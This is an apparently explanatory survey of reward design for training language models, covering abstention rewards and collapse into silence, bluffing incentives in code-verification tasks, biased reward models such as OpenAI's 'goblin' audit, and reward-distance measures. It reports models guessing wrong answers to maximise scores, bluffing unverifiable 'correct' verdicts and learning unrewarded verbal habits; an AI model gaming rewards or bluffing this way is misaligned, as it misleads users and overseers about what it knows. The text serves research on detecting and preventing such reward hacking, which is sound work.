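A model can also decline to answer because it doesn't know, which researchers call abstention. Whether it should abstain depends on what it knows, so the same "I don't know" can be honest from one model and false from another. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models invent answers partly because the usual grading gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model gets the highest expected score by always guessing.

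### The threshold for answering

Kalai and colleagues recommend penalising errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ and an abstention earns 0. A model whose answer has probability q of being right earns q − λ(1 − q) on average by answering. This is positive when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The formula is known as Chow's threshold, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems in 1970. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 4.5 at 82% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. The usual grading has no penalty, so its threshold is zero.

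Adding λ to all three rewards does not change how they compare. A right answer then receives 1 + λ, a wrong one receives 0, and "I don't know" receives a guaranteed λ. This guaranteed reward is justified if it matches the harm a wrong answer would do. If it is larger, the excess is an action preference for abstaining.

### A reward with three values

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with λ = 1, so right answers earn 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. A group with one abstention and one wrong answer gives GRPO no learning signal if the reward is 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, because both rollouts score the same. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1.

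They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents. With the three-valued reward, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-valued reward raised right answers further, to 60.3%, but nearly all the other answers were wrong. On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the model trained with three values abstained 84.5% of the time, while models trained only for accuracy were wrong nearly every time. The model did not abstain much on easy questions in another subject, doing so on only 2.7% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

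The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. The table adds the threshold that each version implies.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues prefer the middle version because it has the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention were worth half a point, the last version would lead 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention.

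### Falling silent

Other researchers had less success with the same reward. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, used it to train two models on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 53.6% of questions, and its right answers fell from 38.7% to 34.9%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 83.0%, and its right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. When they reduced the training batch to 64 questions, the model they tracked soon abstained on everything, and learning stopped because every rollout earned zero.

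In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues explain how training can reach silence even when the best policy would answer many questions. Suppose the model answers a question with probability P = σ(v), where v is an internal score that training adjusts. Answering earns m = (1 + λ)q − λ on average. The push on v is then

$$P(1-P)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

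Here m comes from the reward, and the other term in the brackets comes from the KL penalty, with v₀ as the reference model's score. Both are multiplied by P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. As the model's answer rate approaches zero, this factor therefore reduces the effect of the KL penalty at the same rate as that of the reward.

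The KL penalty is also limited. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, a policy that never answers receives a penalty of about 2.1β, or roughly 0.1 points at β = 0.05. A penalty that measured the divergence in the opposite direction would grow without limit as P approached zero, but standard training doesn't use it.

A shrinking push doesn't cause a collapse by itself. If every prompt had its own score v, it would settle at v₀ + m/β. With λ = 4.5, β = 0.01 and v₀ = 2, a question that the model would get right 90% of the time has m = 0.45, and v settles at 47, so the model answers. At 20% accuracy, m = −3.4 and v settles at −338, so the model abstains. A policy with a separate parameter for each prompt would therefore follow Chow's threshold except on questions very close to it.

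Suppose a language model has 90% accuracy on half the questions and 20% on the other half. The best policy answers only the first half and averages 0.225 points per question, while answering everything averages −1.475. Reducing a general tendency to answer therefore raises the reward at first. Because the model shares its parameters across prompts, it becomes less likely to answer the easy questions as well as the hard ones. By the time it needs to learn to distinguish them, P is so small that learning is very slow.

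Che and colleagues prove that this kind of collapse needs three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average, the prompts must share a bounded confidence signal, and the model must be able to abstain during training. With λ = 1 in the example, answering everything would earn 0.1 on average, and the model wouldn't collapse. With λ = 4.5, the simulated model answered nothing, although the best policy with a strong confidence signal answers 47% of questions. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the average reward rises steadily towards zero as the model stops answering.

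### How normalisation changes the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also override the designer's chosen penalty. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is λ = 4.5, and seven of eight rollouts abstain while the eighth answers wrongly. The mean reward is −0.56 and the standard deviation is 1.49, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65. The advantage would be the same at λ = 1 or λ = 9, and a single right answer in its place would have an advantage of +2.65. When answers are this rare, training favours them if they are right more than 50% of the time, rather than the 82% that λ = 4.5 should require.

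When the model is 70% accurate on a question, the division pushes it towards answering if answers are rare, and the designed penalty pushes it towards abstaining if they are common. The model settles at a rate on the order of one answer per group, so the group size determines how often it answers. The TruthRL reward avoids this distortion because its threshold is already 50%. Algorithms that subtract the mean without dividing also avoid it, but they can still collapse.

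### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B with short factual questions. The model's first token had to be either a signal to answer or a refusal, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly. They mixed questions the model usually got right with enough hard ones that answering everything would lose points. They used an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

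On 500 new questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The median stayed at 1.000 in control runs where they removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. At the end of the collapsed runs, the pushes from the reward and the KL penalty were both essentially zero.

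In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed silent for about 6,000. Its median probability of answering then returned to 1.0, although the mean reached only 0.65. The theory allows such a recovery but predicts that it comes late, and few developers would keep training a model that had been silent for thousands of steps.

The experiments tested one family of models on question sets built to meet the conditions for collapse. They don't show how often ordinary training data meet those conditions, or whether collapse also happens when a model can abstain in its own words.

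### Paying for a claim that nobody can check

When errors are penalised, "I don't know" earns a guaranteed reward, and some reward schemes also guarantee a reward for a confident claim. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) asked models whether a short Python program was correct. A test can confirm a "buggy" answer if the model gives an input on which the program fails, but no test can confirm "correct", because the program might fail on some other input. The researchers therefore gave a reward of b for every "correct", even when the program had a bug, and r for every "buggy" with a working counterexample.

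On a buggy program, the model can bluff by answering "correct" and earn b for certain. If its counterexamples work with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Honesty therefore pays when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of their models had p = 0.735 before reinforcement learning. With b = 0.3, a working counterexample has to earn more than about 0.41 points. The researchers also used logic puzzles in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and they rewarded an unproved "yes" but checked every "no". Across programs, puzzles and a test of abstention, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as giving an honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant items.

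When the ratio is below 1, the outcome can depend on whether the reward gives the model a reason to improve. The researchers compared a checker, which rewards only valid proofs, with a lottery, which rewards honest verdicts with probability p. Both give the same expected reward at the start. On the easier puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker became less honest and then recovered, ending at 68–85% honest verdicts, while all four lottery runs collapsed. Training with the checker had raised the success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1 before the honest attempts disappeared. At a ratio of 0.80, the improvement came too late and the runs with the checker collapsed.

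### The early dip and the ceiling

The comparison of pr with b considers only buggy programs. Training also includes correct ones, where "correct" is the right verdict, and learning to say it there makes the model say it more often about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore derive a stricter condition for honesty to rise at a given step:

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the pull from the correct programs. This pull weakens as the model settles on a verdict for them, so a run with a ratio slightly above 1 first becomes less honest and later recovers. The table shows single runs of the model with p = 0.735. Before training, this model called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct.

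| pr/b | Buggy called buggy, step 10 | Buggy called buggy, step 100 | Correct called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 51% | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 87% | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the share of bugs reported fell to zero by step 30 and was still recovering at step 100. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that the reward encouraged bluffing. When the researchers trained only on buggy programs at the same ratio, the dip disappeared, but by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy.

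The last row shows the opposite error, calling correct programs "buggy". Training on buggy programs pushes the model towards answering "buggy" on correct programs too, and above a ratio of about 2.2 this effect outweighs the push towards "correct" from training on correct programs. A second code model showed the same pattern at a ratio of 3, where it called only 52% of correct programs correct, down from 74%. Averaged over the two kinds of program, accuracy rose above its level before training only in the run at a ratio of 2, from 73% to 76.5%.

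For the logic puzzles, a better solution is to give no reward for an unproved claim, which is possible because a program can check both verdicts. Training with that reward kept the models at least 90% honest. The same solution isn't available for the code task, because a verdict of "correct" has no proof that a test could check.

### The critical penalty on school mathematics

Abstention fits the same formula with the roles reversed, because the sure payment goes to "I don't know". After adding λ to every payment, b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The condition pr/b > 1 becomes p(1 + λ) > λ, or

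$$\lambda < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. The critical penalty is therefore 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of new problems. The table shows how often it abstained on them after 100 training steps.

| Penalty λ | Multiple of the critical penalty | Accuracy needed | Abstained |
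|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | about 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

At four times the critical penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times that penalty, it kept answering because its accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps. But it followed Chow's threshold only loosely, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had previously solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest.

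The critical penalty is the same as the one in the theory of collapse if the model answers nearly everything at the start, as it did here. Che and colleagues require average accuracy to be below λ/(1 + λ), which rearranges to λ above p/(1 − p). Their main proof assumes that accuracy stays fixed, but the run at 1.25 times the critical penalty escaped collapse by becoming more accurate.

The condition also helps to explain why the reward of 1, 0 and −1, which has a critical accuracy of 50%, had such different results. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right on about 53% of the CRAG questions it attempted with retrieved documents, but on only 41% of its attempts at NaturalQuestions. These are test results, so they are only a rough guide to accuracy on the training questions. An accuracy below 50% also doesn't guarantee a collapse. On CRAG without retrieved documents, the model was right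 on 47% of its attempts before training, and it still answered 55% of the questions afterwards.

### Rewards adjusted to difficulty

One way to keep a model from abstaining when it knows the answer is to vary the reward for abstaining by question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates each question's difficulty from p̂, the share of attempted answers in a group that are right. It adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, which encourages abstaining on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones.

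They add this adjustment after GRPO has normalised the rewards. Suppose a group has one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, so that p̂ = 0.25 and the adjustment is 0.5. Under the ordinary three-valued reward, the right answer has an advantage of 1.89. Adding 0.5 to the abstentions' rewards before normalisation would raise the group's mean and spread, reducing the right answer's advantage to 1.26. Adding it afterwards leaves the right answer's advantage at 1.89 and raises only the abstentions' advantage, from 0.38 to 0.88.

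The measured benefit was small. The method identified unanswerable questions better than the three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and its average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the three-valued reward. Each result comes from one run of 20 steps, so chance could account for much of the difference. The method also can't get a model that has stopped answering to start again, because it can't estimate difficulty from a group without answers.

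Gao and colleagues use a simpler test of difficulty, which is whether any rollout in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn 1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use this difficulty-based reward and the other half give 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the model practises answering before it faces the full pressure to abstain. In the second stage, all questions use the difficulty-based reward. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NaturalQuestions.

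| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Reward of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Adjusted reward from the start | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Adjusted reward in two stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

Most of the gain in right answers comes from the two stages, since the adjusted reward alone barely improved on the fixed one. But the first stage must include some reward for abstaining. When the researchers left it out, the model completely stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reward.

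The two-stage method scores higher than the fixed reward if a wrong answer loses 1 point (26.0 against 23.4), but lower if a wrong answer loses 2 points (9.3 against 11.9). The two-stage method's test of difficulty also encourages some poor guesses. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and if it has one, the reward penalises it for abstaining.

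### Generous pay that is later cut

Bottman and Oblomkov propose a schedule based on the success rate. A developer first trains with a checker at a ratio well above 1, then cuts the reward once the model has improved enough for the ratio to stay above 1 after the cut.

On the harder logic puzzles, the model began with p = 0.66, which gave a ratio of 0.92. In three runs from this starting point, the share of honest verdicts fell to 4–15%, then recovered to 20–47% by the end. Adding a first phase of training that rewarded only valid proofs raised p to 0.77, so the same rewards gave a ratio of 1.07. In three runs after this phase, the share of honest verdicts never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. All three runs started from the same improved model, so they don't show how reliably the first phase works.

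The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a low error penalty and raise it as accuracy improves. In one of the mathematics runs with the lowest penalty, accuracy rose to 79% by step 40, which would support a penalty of up to about 3.8 instead of 2.34. The researchers didn't test this schedule on mathematics. It might keep the model answering, but it wouldn't by itself teach the model which questions it shouldn't answer.

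### Reporting confidence and deciding later

A third approach takes abstention out of training. Che and colleagues have the model answer every question and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The squared term, known as the Brier score, penalises a model least on average when it reports its confidence honestly. A model that is right 70% of the time loses an average of 0.21 points if it reports 0.7, and 0.30 if it reports certainty. The developer then sets how confident the model must be for users to see its answer. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 50%. If an error does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 90%. The developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

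The reward for correctness is necessary because the Brier score alone can reward ignorance. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence loses 0.21 points on average, while one that is always wrong and reports zero confidence loses nothing. Setting α above 1 removes this incentive, and the researchers used 2.

The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on the same mixture of questions that had previously led it to stop answering. The share of answers that cleared the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% and 94%, respectively. However, they read the confidence from the model's internal activations with a small added layer. They didn't test whether a model can learn to state its confidence reliably in words.

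Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, leave the language model unchanged and train a small network to estimate the model's chance of success while it writes. The system stops when the estimate falls below a chosen threshold. Phi-3 answered 16% of olympiad problems correctly. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for other ways of choosing when to abstain.

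A confidence threshold is the safest of these repairs against collapse, because training never rewards the language model for staying silent. After training, the developer can also change how heavily to weigh errors. But the threshold needs a good confidence estimate, which is easiest to train where a program can check the answers.

### Guessing in leading models

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a factual test called AA-Omniscience that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. According to Che and colleagues, at least 33 frontier models scored below zero in 2025, meaning they gave more wrong answers than right ones.

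We can't tell from these scores whether the models guess because of their training rewards, their training data or the instructions they receive. A higher score doesn't prove good judgment, since a model that had collapsed into never answering would score zero, which is higher than all 33 models scored.

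## Finding an action preference in a reward or a trained model

A developer who watches only the total reward can easily miss an action preference, because the total rises as the model learns the habit. Checking final answers may not reveal it either. The model that searched the web whenever it saw an irrelevant label lost little accuracy on school mathematics. A reviewer who reads 100 responses has about a 90% chance of missing a habit that appears in one response in a thousand. A habit can also spread to conversations where the developer never rewarded it.

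### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an audit in which all of these difficulties arose. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to count them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not state the starting levels, and it did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

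A larger rise followed with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where the words appeared. Nerdy, one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions asked for playful language, which could explain part of the difference even if the reward had no flaw.

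OpenAI then compared outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Because the compared outputs were for the same task, the difference can't be explained by some tasks inviting both goblins and high scores. But the percentage doesn't measure how large the difference was. Outputs that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favoured a style in which the word was common.

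The reward applied only under the Nerdy instructions, but when OpenAI tracked the words during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. For example, if mentions had risen from 1% to 4% of outputs with the instructions, they might have risen from 0.01% to 0.04% without them. OpenAI also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate chosen responses. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

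OpenAI measured the word counts, the concentration in one personality, the higher scores and the parallel rise. It infers from these measurements that the reward caused the habit, that the habit spread from Nerdy training to other conversations, and that reusing the model's outputs as training examples reinforced it. The evidence for this account is good, because a fashion for goblins on the internet would not explain why mentions of them were so concentrated in one personality. Training the same model with and without the suspect reward would test the account more directly, but OpenAI reports no such experiment.

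OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creature words, and filtered examples containing them out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often once the personality was gone. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions. Such an instruction can hide a habit, but it doesn't change what the model learned. OpenAI gives no results for a model trained after it changed both the reward and the data, so the case doesn't show how well those changes worked.

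### Comparing rollouts with the same outcome

The audit made progress once OpenAI examined one reward signal on its own. Developers can make this easier by recording each term of the reward separately from the start. With GRPO, they should also record how much each term varies among rollouts of the same prompt, because a term that adds the same amount to every rollout's reward has no effect.

A learned reward model gives each rollout only one number, so the developer has to look for the preference in its scores. Suppose a reward model scores eight rollouts, four on an easy problem and four on a hard one. Unknown to the developer, it adds 0.1 whenever a rollout includes a tool call. It also scores answers to the hard problem lower, even when they are right.

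| Rollouts | Problem | Tool call | Answer | Score of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | Yes | Right | 1.1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | Easy | No | Right | 1.0 |
| 5, 6 | Hard | Yes | Right | 0.6 |
| 7 | Hard | Yes | Wrong | 0.1 |
| 8 | Hard | No | Right | 0.5 |

Among right answers to the same problem, the reward model scores those with a tool call 0.1 higher than those without, on both problems. Across the two problems combined, however, the four rollouts with a tool call average 0.60 and the four without average 0.875. Leaving out the wrong answer raises the first average only to 0.77. It remains lower because the policy mostly uses the tool on the hard problem, where all scores are lower.

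GRPO also compares rollouts within each problem. On the easy problem, it gives rollout 1 an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each. Training would therefore encourage needless tool calls, even though the overall averages suggested the opposite.

Real scores are noisier, so an audit needs many such matches, as well as rollouts with and without the tool for each problem. If the policy always calls the tool on hard problems, the developer can forbid the tool in a few rollouts, as EAPO does.

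### Editing a response so that only the action changes

Matched rollouts can still differ in other ways. Those with a tool call may also explain their steps more clearly, and the reward model may be scoring the explanation. A stricter test edits a response so that only the action type changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, had a language model make the edits and defined the effect of an attribute as

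$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y(1)) - R(x, y(0))\big]$$

Here y(1) and y(0) are versions of the same response to prompt x, with and without the attribute. The tests with padded and concise solutions described earlier apply the same idea to length.

The edits usually change more than the intended attribute. A language model that turns a negative film review into a positive one may also correct the spelling. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 for a positive tone and 0.3 for correct spelling. If a negative review with typos scores 1.0, its positive rewrite scores 1.5, and comparing the two suggests that tone adds 0.5. Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the positive version as a negative one. This second rewrite keeps the corrected spelling and scores 1.3, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of 0.2.

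This works if the accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Tone may nearly meet these conditions. A tool call is harder to edit, because removing one also removes its result, and adding one means supplying a plausible result.

A test on edited or specially written pairs of responses can also miss a preference that matters in training. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested reward models for a preference for the word "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses, one with the word and one without. One reward model gave average scores of 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it, and scored the response with the word higher in 76.9% of pairs. Four other reward models gave lower average scores to responses with the word. But when the researchers used them to choose among several sampled responses,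 all four gave higher average scores to the biased ones. The biased responses may have been better in other respects, but choosing the highest-scoring responses would still favour the word.

Lamparth and colleagues give a general reason for such disagreements. A reward's measured dependence on a feature is specific to the set of responses used to measure it, and training changes the responses, so they advise checking the trained policy too.

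All these tests require the developer to suspect a particular action type. OpenAI suspected one because a researcher happened to notice goblins. *RewardExplainer* (2026) searches for candidates more systematically. It generated possible explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and grouped the rest into six likely biases. The researchers then had GPT-4o add a bias to the rejected response in each pair while preserving its substance, and trained the reward model on the new pairs to make it more robust to such cues.

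### Changing the bonus

To test whether a preference in the reward affects behaviour, a developer can train several copies of the model with different bonuses for an action, including zero, and record how often each copy takes it. A larger bonus never makes the best policy take the action less often. If the rate doesn't change, the bonus may be too small or training may not have explored the action enough.

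A developer who tries only one small bonus might wrongly conclude that the preference is harmless because, as with the bonus for length, the odds of the action under the best policy grow exponentially with the bonus. Suppose all responses to a prompt would earn the same reward without the bonus, and the reference model takes the action 0.1% of the time. With a KL penalty of strength 0.04, a bonus of 0.04 raises the rate to only 0.27%, but a bonus of 0.2 raises it to 13%, and a bonus of 0.4 raises it to 96%.

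Each setting needs several training runs, since chance can also change how often a model takes an action. The developer should measure this rate both where the bonus applies and where it doesn't, as OpenAI did with the Nerdy instructions, because the habit may spread beyond where it was rewarded.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A designer who has two rewards, such as a hand-written one and one learned from human choices, can compare them without training a policy. Comparing the raw numbers would be misleading, because potential-based shaping and rescaling change them without changing the best policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance that ignores both, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its first step converts each reward R to

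$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

S and S′ are random states and A is a random action, all drawn independently from distributions that the designer chooses. A shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) becomes zero, because the average contains each of its potentials with the opposite sign. A fixed bonus for an action remains. If "left" and "right" are the only commands and are equally likely, a bonus of b for "right" becomes +b/2 for "right" and −b/2 for "left".

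The second step measures the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with other rewards, so equivalent rewards have a distance of 0. Opposite rewards have a distance of 1, and uncorrelated ones about 0.71. Suppose the converted task reward has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with direction. A bonus of 1 for "right" then gives a distance of 0.23 from the original reward, and a bonus of 0.1 gives 0.025.

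*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that the measure also ignores a constant added to every reward. Such a constant doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, but a constant penalty per step did change it in the grid with a pit. To detect such a difference, the designer has to include the time after an episode ends as a state with zero reward.

If a distance remains, shaping and rescaling can't account for the whole difference between the rewards, though the best policy may still be the same in the current environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards on a three-by-three grid, called Path and Cliff, and found a distance of 0.27. Both rewards have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policy for Cliff incurs a penalty of 1 to stay away from squares with a penalty of 4. Watching an agent that can't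 slip would not have revealed this difference.

A small distance between two rewards can be misleading when the sample leaves out important transitions. To show this, Gleave and colleagues designed a maze reward called Mirage. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gave more reward than at the goal. The distance was 0.017 on transitions from an agent moving at random and 0.00005 on those from an expert, because neither often went near the spot. On a mixture of the two, it was 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage had a true return of about −30, compared with −5 for agents trained on the true reward.

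They also proved an upper limit on the return an agent can lose by training on the wrong reward. The limit is the distance times 16K‖R‖/(1 − γ), where ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward and K measures how poorly the sample covers the transitions the best policies use. At γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.025 allows a loss of up to 40K‖R‖. With 100 states, 4 actions and a uniform sample, K can reach 40,000, so the guarantee is useful only if the distance is tiny or the sample is well chosen.

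Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances with stronger guarantees. One version converts each reward to the average over next states of

$$R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')$$

where V is the return from each state under a fixed policy, such as moving at random. The result is the advantage of each action under that policy. The method then divides each converted reward by its overall size and measures how far apart the two are. Because it uses the environment's own transitions, it also ignores how a reward for an action is divided among the possible next states, provided the average stays the same.

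A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies identically, whereas EPIC can give such rewards a positive distance. STARC distances also give upper and lower limits on the worst loss from using one reward in place of the other. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, distance correlated with lost return at 0.856 for one STARC measure and 0.778 for EPIC. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version scaled from 0 to 1 and says that unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. Under the usual Euclidean distance, though, two unrelated rewards of equal size would be about 0.71 apart on that scale.

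Estimates in large environments can be much less accurate. On a simulated robot arm, where distances ran from 0 to 2, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of it, although the true distance is zero. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards in the expected order. A designer can include a shaped copy in the comparison to see how much of an estimated distance is noise.

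Even an exact distance between two rewards limits only the loss of return, so behaviour can still change a lot. Suppose a robot can take a short route that returns 6 or a long one that returns 5.99, and the short route needs one more left move. A penalty of 0.02 per left move makes the long route best. The robot then loses only 0.01 under the original reward, but it takes a completely different path.

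When a language model's whole response counts as one action, removing potential-based shaping means subtracting each prompt's average score. This is why the comparison of eight rollouts had to stay within each problem. Developers rarely have a true reward to measure against, so they can usually only compare reward models with one another. A small distance between two reward models could mean that they share a bias towards long answers.

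### Checks on rewards for driving

People can often say which of two outcomes is better even if they can't write down the right reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use such judgments in eight checks of a reward. A reward is faulty if it includes unsafe shaping, ranks two drives differently from how people rank them, accepts too much risk, or encourages exploiting a loophole. The other four checks only give warnings, about missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task.

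The researchers applied the checks to 19 papers on self-driving cars and found shaping in 13. One reward included a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In a racing game, a reward for staying near the centre of the track kept cars from taking the best line. None of the eight shaped rewards that the researchers examined in detail clearly separated the true reward from the shaping. They recommend defining the two separately and reporting the return under each.

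Seven of the nine rewards tested gave a higher return to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. One of them gives about 1 point per metre and deducts almost nothing for damage, so the car that crashes gets 501 points and the parked car gets zero.

The other two rewards ranked the crash below staying parked, so the researchers calculated how much risk each would accept. One comes from a paper on crossing intersections. It deducts 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. A successful crossing takes 4 seconds and returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit returns −1. If p is the share of crossings that succeed, driving and waiting have the same return when

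$$0.8p - 10.1(1-p) = -1$$

This gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for every crash. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes about once every 0.11 kilometres. Much of this tolerance comes from the penalty for each step, which penalises waiting. If waiting carried no penalty, the car would need nearly 13 successful crossings per crash to make driving worthwhile. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

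These figures depend on assumptions about speed and distance, and a reward that tolerates crashes doesn't always produce a policy that crashes. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low collision penalty and raising it to its proper value as the policy improves, so that the policy doesn't learn early in training to stay parked.

To find loopholes, they recommend taking a drive that includes an unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove the behaviour, and calculating the return of both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. This applies the editing test for language models to driving, and it too requires someone to notice the behaviour first. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it impractical to check by hand for every unwanted behaviour a driving reward might encourage. It suggests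 software that generates critical traffic scenarios as a first step towards automating the checks.
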